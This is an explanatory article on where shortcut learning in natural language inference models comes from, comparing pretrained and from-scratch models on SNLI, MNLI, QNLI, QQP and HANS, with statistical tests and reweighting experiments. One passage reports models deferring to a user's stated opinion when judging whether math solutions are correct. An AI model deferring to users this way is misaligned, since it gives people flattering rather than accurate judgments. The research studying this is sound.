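# Do dataset shortcuts come from pretraining or from finetuning data? Tests with models trained from scratch

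## The question and the terms it needs

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) is definitely true, definitely false, or possibly either, given another sentence (the premise). These three answers are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. Many researchers train and test their programs on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) counted the SNLI training examples that contain the word "nobody" and found that 2,368 are labelled contradiction and only 13 have another label. A program could get more than 99 per cent of these examples right by answering "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears and ignoring the rest of the input. Models trained on SNLI do learn to rely on cues of this kind.

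The pattern comes from the way people wrote the examples. The task doesn't require it, since a sentence containing "nobody" can also be an entailment, as when "The street is empty" entails "Nobody is in the street". Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed about 2,500 crowd workers the captions of photographs and asked for three new captions each time: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. A quick way to write a false caption is to deny the true one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) illustrates the habit with "A boy in a large pool", which becomes "Nobody is in a pool". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, list "nobody",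 "no", "never" and "nothing" among the strong indicators of contradiction, and suggest that workers relied on such habits to finish the job quickly. They also point out that the collection as a whole can be skewed even if every example in it is correct.

A spurious correlation is a statistical association in the data between a label and a feature that is not part of the task. A shortcut is a decision rule in the trained model that relies on such a feature. The 2,368 examples establish a spurious correlation, but it takes an experiment to determine whether a given model has the shortcut. How widely the word "spurious" applies is debatable. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in any language-understanding task, every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious. Serrano and colleagues rely on that position only for inference and for spotting duplicate questions, where few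 people would dispute it.

A model trained on SNLI that has the "nobody" shortcut may have learned some or all of it from pretraining rather than from SNLI, the more obvious source. Most language models of the past several years were trained on billions of words of other text before they were trained on SNLI. The source matters for removing the shortcut. A cleaner pretraining corpus will not prevent it if the labelled data and ordinary training are enough to produce it, but repairing the labelled data may not be enough if pretraining contributes.

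### How the models learn

Pretraining is training on a large general corpus before the model sees the data for any particular task. The standard early example is Google's BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15 per cent of the word pieces at random, hid most of those, and trained the model to recover the originals from the surrounding text. They also trained it to tell whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source text. Neither task needs human annotators, because the answers come from the text itself.

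Finetuning trains a pretrained model further on a labelled dataset for one task, called the task data here, and can change all the model's parameters. A model trained from scratch starts from random weights and learns only from the task data. Many models without BERT-style pretraining don't meet this condition, because they start from word vectors computed from a large outside corpus. Serrano and colleagues avoided this by computing the word vectors for their from-scratch models from the task data alone.

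BERT is a transformer, a network built around self-attention. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer computes a new representation by mixing in information from the other tokens, with weights that depend on what those tokens are. In BERT, every token can draw on the tokens both before and after it. As *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) explains, BERT places a special token at the front of each input, and after finetuning the classifier uses that token's final representation as a summary of the whole sequence. The smaller of the two main BERT models has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. RoBERTa, a close relative common in this literature, is pretrained without BERT's exercise with pairs of passages.

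A recurrent network reads the text one token at a time and carries a state forward, so information about early words has to last through every later step. The usual kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has learned gates that control what enters and leaves the state. Researchers often run one LSTM left to right and another right to left and combine the two.

### The datasets

SNLI has about 570,000 pairs. A typical one has the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing", the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport", and the label entailment. Because every premise is a photo caption, the language is plain and concrete. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built the broader MultiNLI, or MNLI, with 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls.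 Crowd workers again wrote one true, one possible and one false sentence for each premise. In one telephone example, the speaker recalls that "someone else noticed it", and the worker's contradiction is "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all." In this example, at least, the habit of contradicting by negation seems to have carried over to a new genre.

In QNLI, a model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Wang, Singh and colleagues built it for *GLUE* (2018) from SQuAD, an existing collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They paired each question with each sentence of its passage and discarded pairs with few words in common. For example, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reprints a SQuAD question about what a higher concentration of oxygen in a patient's lungs displaces. The passage's sentence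 on oxygen displacing carbon monoxide would make a positive example, and its sentence on bacteria that cause gas gangrene would make a negative one if the pair passed the filter. QNLI has about 105,000 training pairs. No crowd worker wrote a sentence to fit a label, which removes one way that cues enter SNLI and MNLI.

Quora Question Pairs (QQP) has about 364,000 training pairs of questions from Quora, each labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. In Hugging Face's copy, "What are disadvantages of a mixed economy in France?" and the same question without "in France" are labeled as not duplicates. The two share nearly all their words, so a model that relied on word overlap would wrongly classify them as duplicates.

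HANS is a different sort of thing, a test set whose authors designed it to expose shortcuts that models might pick up from MNLI. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, around three faulty rules:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
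- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. The rule fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. The rule fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept".

Half the pairs agree with the rule they target and half contradict it. A model that follows the rules always answers "entailment", so it gets every pair that contradicts its rule wrong. Training on MNLI encourages a model to adopt these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it.

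### Where a shortcut could come from

A shortcut could come from the pretraining corpora, the task data or the learner. The learner consists of the architecture, the objective that training minimises on the task data, and the optimiser that adjusts the weights. Together these give a model its inductive bias, a preference for some rules over others that fit the training data equally well. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a recurrent network might favour the subsequence rule because its architecture takes words in linear order. The objective averages error over examples, so a rule that is right 99 times in 100 leaves little error to push the model towards a better one. The optimiser may also reach simple rules first.

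*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) sorts the origins of shortcuts into skewed training data, the pretrained model and the finetuning process. Its training data category includes both pretraining corpora and labelled datasets, which suits a survey of remedies but obscures the distinction between pretraining and finetuning data. The paper also treats the pretraining objective as a property of the model, whereas here a change in how a model learns from its general corpus counts as a change in pretraining.

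Work on more recent systems does separate pretraining from what follows it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) treats biases from pretraining and biases from finetuning as two problems, and looks for the former by prompting models such as GPT-4o. This is an imprecise test, since developers had already trained these models further after pretraining. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) emphasizes the task data. It argues that a curated finetuning set carries incidental properties from its collection process, and that the finetuned model can reproduce them even on inputs unlike any in the set.

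### Why the label has to come from somewhere

The pretraining corpora cannot contain the correlation between "nobody" and contradiction in the form in which SNLI contains it, because they do not contain the label. This follows from how finetuning attaches a classifier. Devlin and colleagues add one new layer, a matrix $W$ with a row of weights $w_k$ for each label $k$. If $C$ is the summary representation of the input, the model's probability for label $k$ is

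$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot C)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot C)}$$

For three labels and the smaller BERT, $W$ holds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, the only parameters that start at random values instead of pretrained ones. Suppose pretraining has given every input containing "nobody" a very distinctive $C$. Before finetuning, that $C$ is still as likely to favour the entailment row as the contradiction row, because both rows are drawn at random in the same way and only training on the task data makes them differ systematically. If someone had swapped the labels contradiction and entailment throughout SNLI, the same pretrained model would have learned "nobody" as a sign of entailment.

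Pretraining can still make shortcuts much easier to learn during finetuning. To recover hidden words, a model has to represent what sort of word fits where, and it may well learn similar representations for "nobody", "never" and "nothing". Finetuning then needs few examples to link a label to the whole group, including words that are rare in the task data. BERT's pretraining on pairs of passages may likewise teach it to measure how much two texts have in common, which is most of what the overlap rule needs. Pretraining also stores associations between words. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes models that associate Bill Gates with founding Microsoft so strongly that they answer that he is its founder even when the text they are given is only about a visit to a Microsoft building.

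The argument about labels no longer holds when the labels are words. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* presents T5, a model that produces every answer as text, so that in one of its tasks the label 0 becomes the word "False". People who prompt a large language model do much the same when they ask it to reply "contradiction" or "entailment". Those words occur alongside other words in the pretraining corpora, so a model can prefer one of them before it has seen any task data. Song and colleagues report that models prefer particular label words whatever the prompt, and that performance drops when researchers replace meaningful labels with strings such as "@#$". For prompted models, then, pretraining can supply both the feature and its link to the label.

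### What a model trained from scratch can show

The most direct way to control for pretraining is to train a model from random weights on the same task data and test it for the same shortcut.

If a model trained from scratch learns the shortcut, the task data and the learner are enough to produce it. This is a strong result, but it does not show that pretraining contributes nothing in a pretrained model. A pretrained model may learn the same rule faster, base it on different features, or extend it to words that the from-scratch model never connects with it. Pretraining might also weaken the shortcut by making better rules easier to learn.

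If the shortcut does not appear in the model trained from scratch, pretraining becomes the suspected source, but only if the two models are otherwise comparable, and they seldom are. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* reports that T5 reached about 68 per cent accuracy on MNLI without pretraining and about 84 per cent with it. A model that far behind may lack a shortcut because it has learned less overall, or it may rely more on crude cues because it has learned nothing better, so the accuracy gap can distort the comparison in either direction. When the from-scratch model is an LSTM and the pretrained one is a transformer, the difference in architecture could also explain any contrast between them.

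Training a model from scratch removes both the outside text and the practice at predicting hidden words. Self-pretraining keeps the practice but drops the outside text. The model first learns to predict hidden words in the task's own text, without the labels, and then trains on the labels. If a difference between the pretrained and from-scratch models disappears with self-pretraining, the outside text was not needed to produce it.

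### Dataset shortcuts and other biases

Much of the literature calls all this "bias", a word that, as Serrano and colleagues note, also covers historically rooted social inequity and several other things. A social bias associates a group of people with a trait or role, such as the assumption that a doctor is a man. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement of the kind psychologists describe in people, and researchers now look for counterparts in language models. For instance, Song and colleagues compare a model's tendency to choose the answer that has appeared most often in its prompt with the A-not-B error from cognitive science. The categories can overlap, and some work handles them together. *C2PO* (2025), for example, treats both stereotypes and structural cues as shortcuts that rely on features that should not matter.

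Social biases and dataset shortcuts differ in where they can originate. Ordinary text can contain the whole association between doctors and men without annotators or labels, so a model can learn it in pretraining. But a new classifier can learn to link "nobody" with the contradiction label only from the task data. Several of the most direct comparisons of pretraining and finetuning study social or cognitive biases, and a finding that one of these biases comes from pretraining is only weak evidence about the origin of the shortcuts that models learn from SNLI.

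## Measuring a shortcut in the data and in the trained model

Comparing a pretrained model with one trained from scratch requires measuring how strongly a feature predicts a label in the task data, and then how much each model relies on that feature. Reliance is harder to measure. A model that predicts "contradiction" for a sentence pair containing "nobody" may be relying on that word or on the meaning of the two sentences. Since contradiction is nearly always the correct label for such pairs, a high score on them doesn't show which one it used.

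### How strongly a word predicts a label

The z-score in *Competency Problems* starts from the assumption that a single word should carry no information about the label. SNLI has three labels in equal numbers, so each should accompany about a third of a word's appearances. If a word appears $n$ times, and a share $\hat{p}$ of those appearances come with a given label, then

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

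with $p_0 = 1/3$. The denominator is the standard deviation that chance alone would give to a share computed from $n$ appearances, so $z$ is the distance from one third in units of chance variation. For "nobody", $\hat{p}$ is 2,368/2,381, or 0.9945, the denominator is 0.00966, and $z$ is about 68. (*Competency Problems* counts every appearance of a word, while these figures count sentence pairs, but few pairs are likely to contain "nobody" twice.)

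The paper allows a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and divides it among the 28,000 words in the vocabulary, which puts the threshold at a $z$ of about 5. A word as common as "nobody" would cross this threshold if as few as 38 per cent of its appearances came with one label.

Earlier searches for such words, including the one by Gururangan and colleagues, used pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of $\hat{p}$ divided by the label's overall share. When the labels are balanced, this ranks words by $\hat{p}$ alone. A word that appears only once in the dataset, in a contradiction, has a z-score of only 1.4 but outranks "nobody" on this measure, so researchers had to exclude rare words with arbitrary cutoffs.

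The z-score has the opposite weakness, because it grows with the square root of $n$. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* reports that in SNLI "nobody has" appears 340 times, always with contradiction, and "in the" appears 33,127 times, 42 per cent of them with contradiction. The formula gives "nobody has" a $z$ of about 26 and "in the" a $z$ of about 33, although a model would gain very little from using "in the" as a cue. This is why Serrano and colleagues removed common function words before picking the 50 words with the highest z-scores for each SNLI label. Their contradiction list includes "sleeping", "nobody", "cat" and "tv", their entailment list includes "outdoors", "person" and "animal", and their neutral list includes "friends", "tall" and "sad".

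Dataset size has the same effect. *Competency Problems* models biased writing in a task with two equally common labels. Suppose writers discard an example with probability $r$ if it pairs "amazing" with a negative label. They keep all the positive examples with the word and a fraction $1 - r$ of the negative ones, so the positive share is $1/(2 - r)$, or two thirds when $r$ is one half. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged but keeps raising $z$. A random sample of about a quarter of SNLI has many fewer words above the threshold than the full dataset, though the writers and their habits are the same. A count of "significant" words is therefore a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes.

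### Predicting the label from half the input

A partial-input baseline measures how well a classifier can predict the label from all the cues in one part of the input. For natural language inference, the researcher trains a classifier on the hypotheses and labels, without the premises. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so with clean data a classifier that sees only one of them should do no better than always choosing the most common label.

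*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* reports this test on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained transformer. The model reached 89.4 per cent accuracy with both sentences and 61.6 per cent with the hypothesis alone. Always choosing one label would give 33.3 per cent. A model that answered 42 per cent of the pairs correctly and chose labels at random for the rest would get about the same accuracy as the hypothesis-only model.

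The paper proposes 61.6 per cent as the proper baseline for SNLI, and attributes accuracy between 33.3 and 61.6 per cent to spurious correlations. This seems right as a warning about how to read SNLI scores. But a classifier without the premise can use only cues in the hypothesis, while a model given both sentences may reach the same answers by comparing them. So the baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but not whether the two-sentence model uses it. It also misses cues that need both sentences, such as word overlap.

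ELECTRA-Small is itself pretrained, which may have made the cues easier for it to exploit and further complicates the question of where shortcuts come from. Measuring how much of the shortcut can be learned from the task data alone would require training a hypothesis-only classifier from scratch.

### Comparing usual-label and unusual-label examples

To measure how much a trained model relies on a word, Serrano and colleagues divide the dataset's existing test examples that contain the word into two groups. Usual-label examples have the label most associated with the word in the training data, and unusual-label examples have a different label. A model with the shortcut should be more accurate on the usual-label examples than on the unusual-label ones. Accuracy over both groups combined doesn't reveal the shortcut, because following the correlation raises it.

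Some gap may arise by luck, and the permutation test calculates how often. Suppose the model is no better on one group than on the other. Its errors are then equally likely to fall on any example, and every way of distributing them is equally probable. With $u$ usual-label examples, $v$ unusual-label examples and $c$ correct answers in total, the probability that exactly $k$ of the correct answers fall in the usual-label group is

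$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{u}{k}\binom{v}{c-k}}{\binom{u+v}{c}}$$

The p-value is the sum of $P(k)$ over the observed $k$ and all larger values. It is exact because the formula counts every arrangement.

Suppose a model gets 9 of 10 usual-label examples right and 2 of 5 unusual-label examples right. It has made 4 errors on 15 examples, and there are $\binom{15}{4} = 1{,}365$ ways to place them. The usual-label group does at least this well if it has one error or none. If it has one, there are 10 places for that error and $\binom{5}{3} = 10$ ways to place the other three among the unusual-label examples, which makes 100 arrangements. If it has none, all four errors fall among the five unusual-label examples, which can happen in 5 ways. The p-value, the probability of the usual-label group doing at least this well by chance, is therefore 105/1,365, or about 0.077.

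The test assumes that the model is equally likely to guess any label, a simplification that Serrano and colleagues acknowledge. A model that overuses "contradiction" for reasons unrelated to the word "nobody" would also do better on examples where "nobody" appears with its usual label. They consider the assumption roughly accurate for their data and note that weighting each arrangement by its probability would remove it.

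### Why p-values do not rank models

If every count in the example is ten times as large, the model gets 90 of 100 usual-label examples and 20 of 50 unusual-label examples right. The accuracies are still 90 and 40 per cent, and the model relies on the word as much as before, but the p-value falls from 0.077 to about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. The table adds two more invented models.

| Usual-label examples correct | Unusual-label examples correct | Accuracy gap | Ratio of error rates | p-value |
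|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 50 points | 6 | 0.077 |
| 90 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 50 points | 6 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 850 of 1,000 | 390 of 500 | 7 points | 1.5 | under 0.001 |
| 99 of 100 | 47 of 50 | 5 points | 6 | 0.11 |

The model in the third row has a gap of 7 points, compared with 50 for the first model, but its p-value is far smaller. A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of evidence for it, so a tiny p-value may only reflect a large test set. It can support the claim that a model is biased, but p-values don't rank models by how biased they are.

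Using the same test set for both models removes only part of the problem. The models in the second and fourth rows are tested on the same 150 examples, and three quarters of each model's errors are on unusual-label examples. The weaker model makes 40 errors and the stronger one makes 4. With only 4 errors, the uneven split could easily be due to chance. Models trained from scratch are usually the weaker ones in a comparison, so they can produce smaller p-values just because they make more errors.

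The accuracy gap also shrinks as a model approaches a perfect score. In the fourth row the gap is smaller, but the ratio of error rates is still 6. Because no single number is enough, a useful report gives the correct and total counts for both groups, so that readers can compute the gap and the ratio, and a confidence interval for the gap. A standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 35 to 65 points in the second row and from about 3 to 11 in the third. To claim that one model is more biased than another, researchers need an interval for the difference between the two models' gaps on the same examples.

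When a task has three labels, a model's wrong answers can help show whether it uses a shortcut. A model that relies on the word "nobody" as a shortcut should choose "contradiction" when it gets an unusual-label example wrong. If the examples are merely difficult, its errors should be spread more evenly over the two wrong labels. This check is impossible for QNLI and QQP, which have only two labels.

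### Gaps that are not shortcuts

An accuracy gap can have causes other than a shortcut, and some features of the test can hide a real gap. Serrano and colleagues pool their roughly 150 SNLI words into a single test, which avoids the seven or eight false positives that 150 separate tests would produce on average at the conventional 5 per cent threshold. But pooling also allows an example to belong to both the usual-label and unusual-label groups. For instance, a contradiction with the hypothesis "Nobody is outdoors" has the usual label for "nobody" and an unusual label for "outdoors".

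Examples that belong to both groups bring the two accuracies closer together. If we add 10 shared examples to the small case above and the model gets 8 of them right, it scores 17 of 20 on the usual-label group and 10 of 15 on the unusual-label group. The gap falls from 50 points to about 18, though the model has not changed. The formula for $P(k)$ also assumes the groups are separate, so it no longer applies as written. Reporting results on the examples that belong to only one group would show how much the overlap matters.

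The unusual-label examples may also be harder or mislabelled. Serrano and colleagues raise this possibility for "favorite" in SNLI. Photo captions rarely reveal what anyone likes best, so a sentence about someone's favourite thing should nearly always be neutral, and examples with another label may be of poor quality. Label errors are a particular problem for the strongest cues. Only 13 of the 2,381 training pairs with "nobody" have an unusual label. If all 2,381 were really contradictions, an error rate of just over 0.5% would produce those 13. A model that classified every pair correctly would then be marked wrong on the whole unusual-label group.

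McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, finetuned 100 BERT models on MNLI and found that 526 of the 9,815 development examples were missed by every model. Some of these examples have doubtful labels. In one pair labeled entailment, the premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis attributes that figure to "the report", which the premise never mentions. Other examples have correct labels but require counting or knowing what a nod is. Some have high word overlap but are not entailments, which fits a shortcut of predicting entailment from overlap. An accuracy gap on natural test examples can therefore combine errors from doubtful labels, missing skills or knowledge, and the shortcut.

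### Test sets built to separate the rules

Purpose-built test sets such as HANS offer more control, because they contain thousands of pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Serrano and colleagues object that such sets probably contain undetected biases, and that each usually covers a single kind of behaviour. A model may also score poorly because it is unfamiliar with sentences such as "The doctor near the actor danced", which are unlike most of those in MNLI.

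An easier option is to filter an existing test set. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) used a "hard" part of MNLI, made up of the examples a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Filtering keeps the natural text, but it is likely to collect mislabelled examples too, since a classifier that has learned the usual pattern will tend to get those wrong.

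Contrast pairs control for the wording of the hypothesis. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* uses a language model to rewrite the premise so that the label changes but the hypothesis doesn't. Any cue in the hypothesis then occurs equally often with both labels. The paper counts a pair as consistent only if the classifier gets both versions right. Before the paper's extra training, consistency was 63.5 per cent and accuracy on ordinary SNLI was 89.4 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because a model that got 80 per cent of the examples right, with independent errors, would have a consistency of 64 per cent.

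Editing a dataset can also introduce new correlations. *Competency Problems* shows that, under strong assumptions, edits to a biased dataset remove the correlations between words and labels only if they change the label about half the time. In a set of edited yes-or-no questions, the label changed for 43 per cent of occurrences of the median word, and almost no correlations remained detectable. In a set of edited film reviews, the label changed every time, and the correlations were about as widespread as before.

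### Changing the cue and leaving the rest alone

If a cue can be separated from the content, a researcher can change it and observe how the prediction changes. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) does this for two tasks. In the first, a language model predicts whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the cue is a final sentence with the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". In the second, the model predicts from a short biography whether a person is an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue is the person's gender.

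Their measure of shortcut strength is the average change in the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other) when only the cue changes. Unlike a p-value, it does not grow with the number of test examples, and its expected size follows from the training data. In the main occupation experiment 95 per cent of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95 per cent of the paralegals are women. If the model reproduces this correlation exactly, changing the subject from a man to a woman should raise the log-odds of "paralegal" by

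$$\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} - \log\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 5.9$$

For a biography that is otherwise evenly balanced, this moves the probability of "paralegal" from 5 to 95 per cent.

The method requires an edit that doesn't change the correct answer, which rules out the standard SNLI case. Replacing "nobody" with "somebody" in "Nobody is in a pool" reverses the meaning, so the prediction ought to change. *Competency Problems* uses a cruder test that gives a finetuned model only the cue word in place of the sentence pair and records the probability of each label. For a small transformer trained on SNLI, the 50 words with the highest z-scores for contradiction raised the probability of that label by 12.5 points more than the 50 words with the lowest. The difference was 14.7 points for entailment and 7.9 for neutral. These effect sizes suggest that the model learned even fairly mild correlations.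 But real inputs are not single words, and the paper acknowledges that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

Finding a cue in a model's internal representation does not show that the model uses it to make predictions, so a shortcut also has to be measured in the predictions. Mendelson and Belinkov trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from BERT's internal representation whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise. The probe was right 88.8 per cent of the time for ordinary BERT finetuned on MNLI. One training method meant to reduce shortcuts raised accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict the overlap rule from 38.9 to 75.3 per cent. That model used the cue less, but probe accuracy rose to 93.6 per cent.

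### Reference models trained on balanced data

A low score on a hard test set does not show how well a model without the shortcut would have done. To measure this, Matton and colleagues finetune the same models on balanced data, in which each form of the cue is equally common with both labels. They then test both versions on data where the training correlation is reversed. For example, in the mathematics task, most of the incorrect solutions in the standard training data come with an opinion that the solution is incorrect. In the reversed test, most of the correct solutions come with that opinion. The reversed test uses the same solutions as the tests that keep or remove the correlation, so its problems are no harder.

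They score the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Random guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over six models, the results for finetuning on the whole text were:

| Task | Standard training | Balanced training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.062 | 0.688 | 0.626 |
| Occupation | 0.271 | 0.938 | 0.667 |

A score of 0.062 is far below chance, which means the models were mostly ranking solutions by the opinion attached to them. Without the reference, the mathematics shortcut would look much worse than the other. The differences in the last column suggest that the correlation reduced performance by similar amounts in both tasks, and that grading mathematics is harder for these models.

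Models can score higher than the reference. When the researchers trained them to predict only the answer and not the rest of the text, the balanced mathematics score rose to 0.791. Each result also comes from a single training run per model. More importantly here, balancing the task data removes the correlation only from that data. The six models had already been through pretraining and instruction training, and without finetuning they scored 0.113 on the reversed mathematics test. They evidently deferred to the user's opinion before they saw the task data, so a balanced reference may still contain some of the same shortcut.

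Balancing was easy in the mathematics task because the researchers attached the opinions themselves. In SNLI, the cues are thousands of ordinary words, and each pair contains several, so researchers cannot assign them at random.

### How much one training run can show

Every measure so far describes a single trained model, and a second run on the same data can give a very different result. McCoy, Min and Linzen finetuned their 100 models from the same pretrained BERT, varying only the starting weights of the new classifier layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI's development set stayed between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On the HANS pairs that contradict the lexical overlap rule, it ranged from 5 to 55 per cent, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 12. For pairs that exchange subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the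 doctor", the range was 0 to 66 per cent.

Results for the subsequence rule varied less. Accuracy on the pairs that contradict it was between 1 and 14 per cent, so every run failed on them. A cue as reliable as "nobody" may also produce similar results in every run, but confirming that would take repeated runs.

Part of any difference between runs comes from which examples the test set happens to contain. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) separates this part from differences in true quality for BERT finetuned 1,000 times on a small paraphrase dataset. For the smaller BERT, test error varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that true quality varied by only 0.21. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation was in true quality. The HANS category has 5,000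 pairs, so the choice of test examples would contribute less than one point and cannot explain the HANS result.

All 100 models share their pretraining and task data, so the differences between them must come from the learner, in particular from the random choices in training. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many solutions fit MNLI about equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work by Juneja and colleagues found that the models that handle the overlap pairs relatively well and the models that fail on them lie in different basins, which are regions of possible weights with low training error, separated by barriers of higher error.

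This variation limits what comparing two single runs can show. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two runs of the same procedure has a standard deviation of about 17, so chance alone will often produce differences of 20 points or more. With ten runs on each side, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is about 5 points. Models trained from scratch may need even more runs, because all their weights start at random. McCoy, Min and Linzen expect that repeating BERT's pretraining would also increase the spread, and they cite earlier work in which recurrent networks with the same design and training data generalised in different ways.

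One run from scratch can show that a shortcut does not require pretraining. Showing that models trained from scratch lack the shortcut, or have more or less of it than pretrained ones, requires several runs of each. For each combination of dataset and weighting, Serrano and colleagues finetuned three RoBERTa models but trained only one LSTM from scratch. The three RoBERTa p-values for ordinary SNLI span about twelve orders of magnitude.

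## Rebalancing the task data and training recurrent networks from scratch

Serrano and colleagues first confirmed that RoBERTa models finetuned on SNLI and on QQP do better on usual-label examples than on unusual-label ones. RoBERTa had also learned from a large general corpus, so they tested whether the finetuning data was responsible for this bias. They changed the task data so that single words predicted the label less well, kept the rest of the training procedure the same, and repeated the comparison. The bias weakened but remained, so they trained recurrent networks from scratch on the same data to see whether pretraining could explain what was left.

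### How the reweighting works

Adding new examples to offset the old correlations was another option, but Serrano and colleagues wanted to avoid machine-generated text, which can bring in artefacts of its own. They kept the existing examples and changed how much each one counts. Every training example $i$ gets a weight $q_i$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For every word $j$ and every label $y$, they should satisfy

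$$\frac{\sum_i q_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\{i \text{ contains } j \text{ and has label } y\}}{\sum_i q_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\{i \text{ contains } j\}} = \frac{1}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of labels. The fraction on the left is the share of the word's total weight that falls on examples with label $y$. In SNLI, each label should have a third of the weight of every word.

For "nobody", the 2,368 contradictions should have a third of the total weight and the 13 other examples two thirds. Each of the 13 must therefore count, on average, $2 \times 2{,}368/13 \approx 364$ times as much as a contradiction. If the total weight of the word stays the same, each contradiction drops to about a third of its normal weight and the others rise to an average of about 122 times normal. Few cues need such extreme weights. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced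 Sampling* reports that "is sleeping" goes with contradiction 86 per cent of the time, which gives a ratio of about 12.

Balancing thousands of words at once is harder, because each example contains several words but has only one weight. Suppose an entailment pair contains both "nobody" and "outdoors". Raising its weight helps to balance "nobody" but makes "outdoors" worse, since "outdoors" already goes mostly with entailment. Serrano and colleagues looked for the best compromise by minimising the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, summed over all words and labels. They wrote each weight as

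$$q_i = \frac{\exp a_i}{\sum_k \exp a_k}$$

and let the optimiser adjust the numbers $a_i$ freely. This is the softmax function, and it always produces positive weights that add up to 1. They then multiplied each example's training loss by $q_i$ times the number of examples, so an example of average weight counts as it did before.

They applied this to every word that appears in at least 100 training examples, which is many more words than the 100 to 150 per dataset that they used to test the models. They left out "recess" in SNLI and "gobi" and "weakest" in QQP, because each of these words never appears with one of the labels, and no weighting can balance that.

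### Imbalance before and after

They measured imbalance as the absolute difference between each word's label shares and the target, averaged over all words and labels. The last two columns of the table show what share the most common label would have for a word with exactly this average imbalance, assuming that any other labels split the rest equally.

| Dataset | Words balanced | Imbalance before | Imbalance after | Top label before | Top label after |
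|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 42% | 39% |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 | 37% | 46% |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 54% | 51% |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 65% | 55% |

The average imbalance fell by about 70 per cent on QNLI and QQP but only 30 per cent on SNLI. On MNLI it nearly quadrupled, and Serrano and colleagues dropped that dataset from the rest of the experiment. They point out that MNLI had very little imbalance to begin with, so reducing it further would be difficult. That doesn't explain why the imbalance grew so much, since leaving all the weights equal would have kept it at 0.022.

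A likely reason is that the optimiser was minimising something slightly different from the reported average. According to a footnote, the equation can be multiplied through by the word's total weight, to cover words whose weight is zero. If this was done, a gap in a rare word adds almost nothing to the quantity being minimised, although it counts as much as any other gap in the reported average. The optimiser could then reduce the gaps for common words by letting those for rare words grow.

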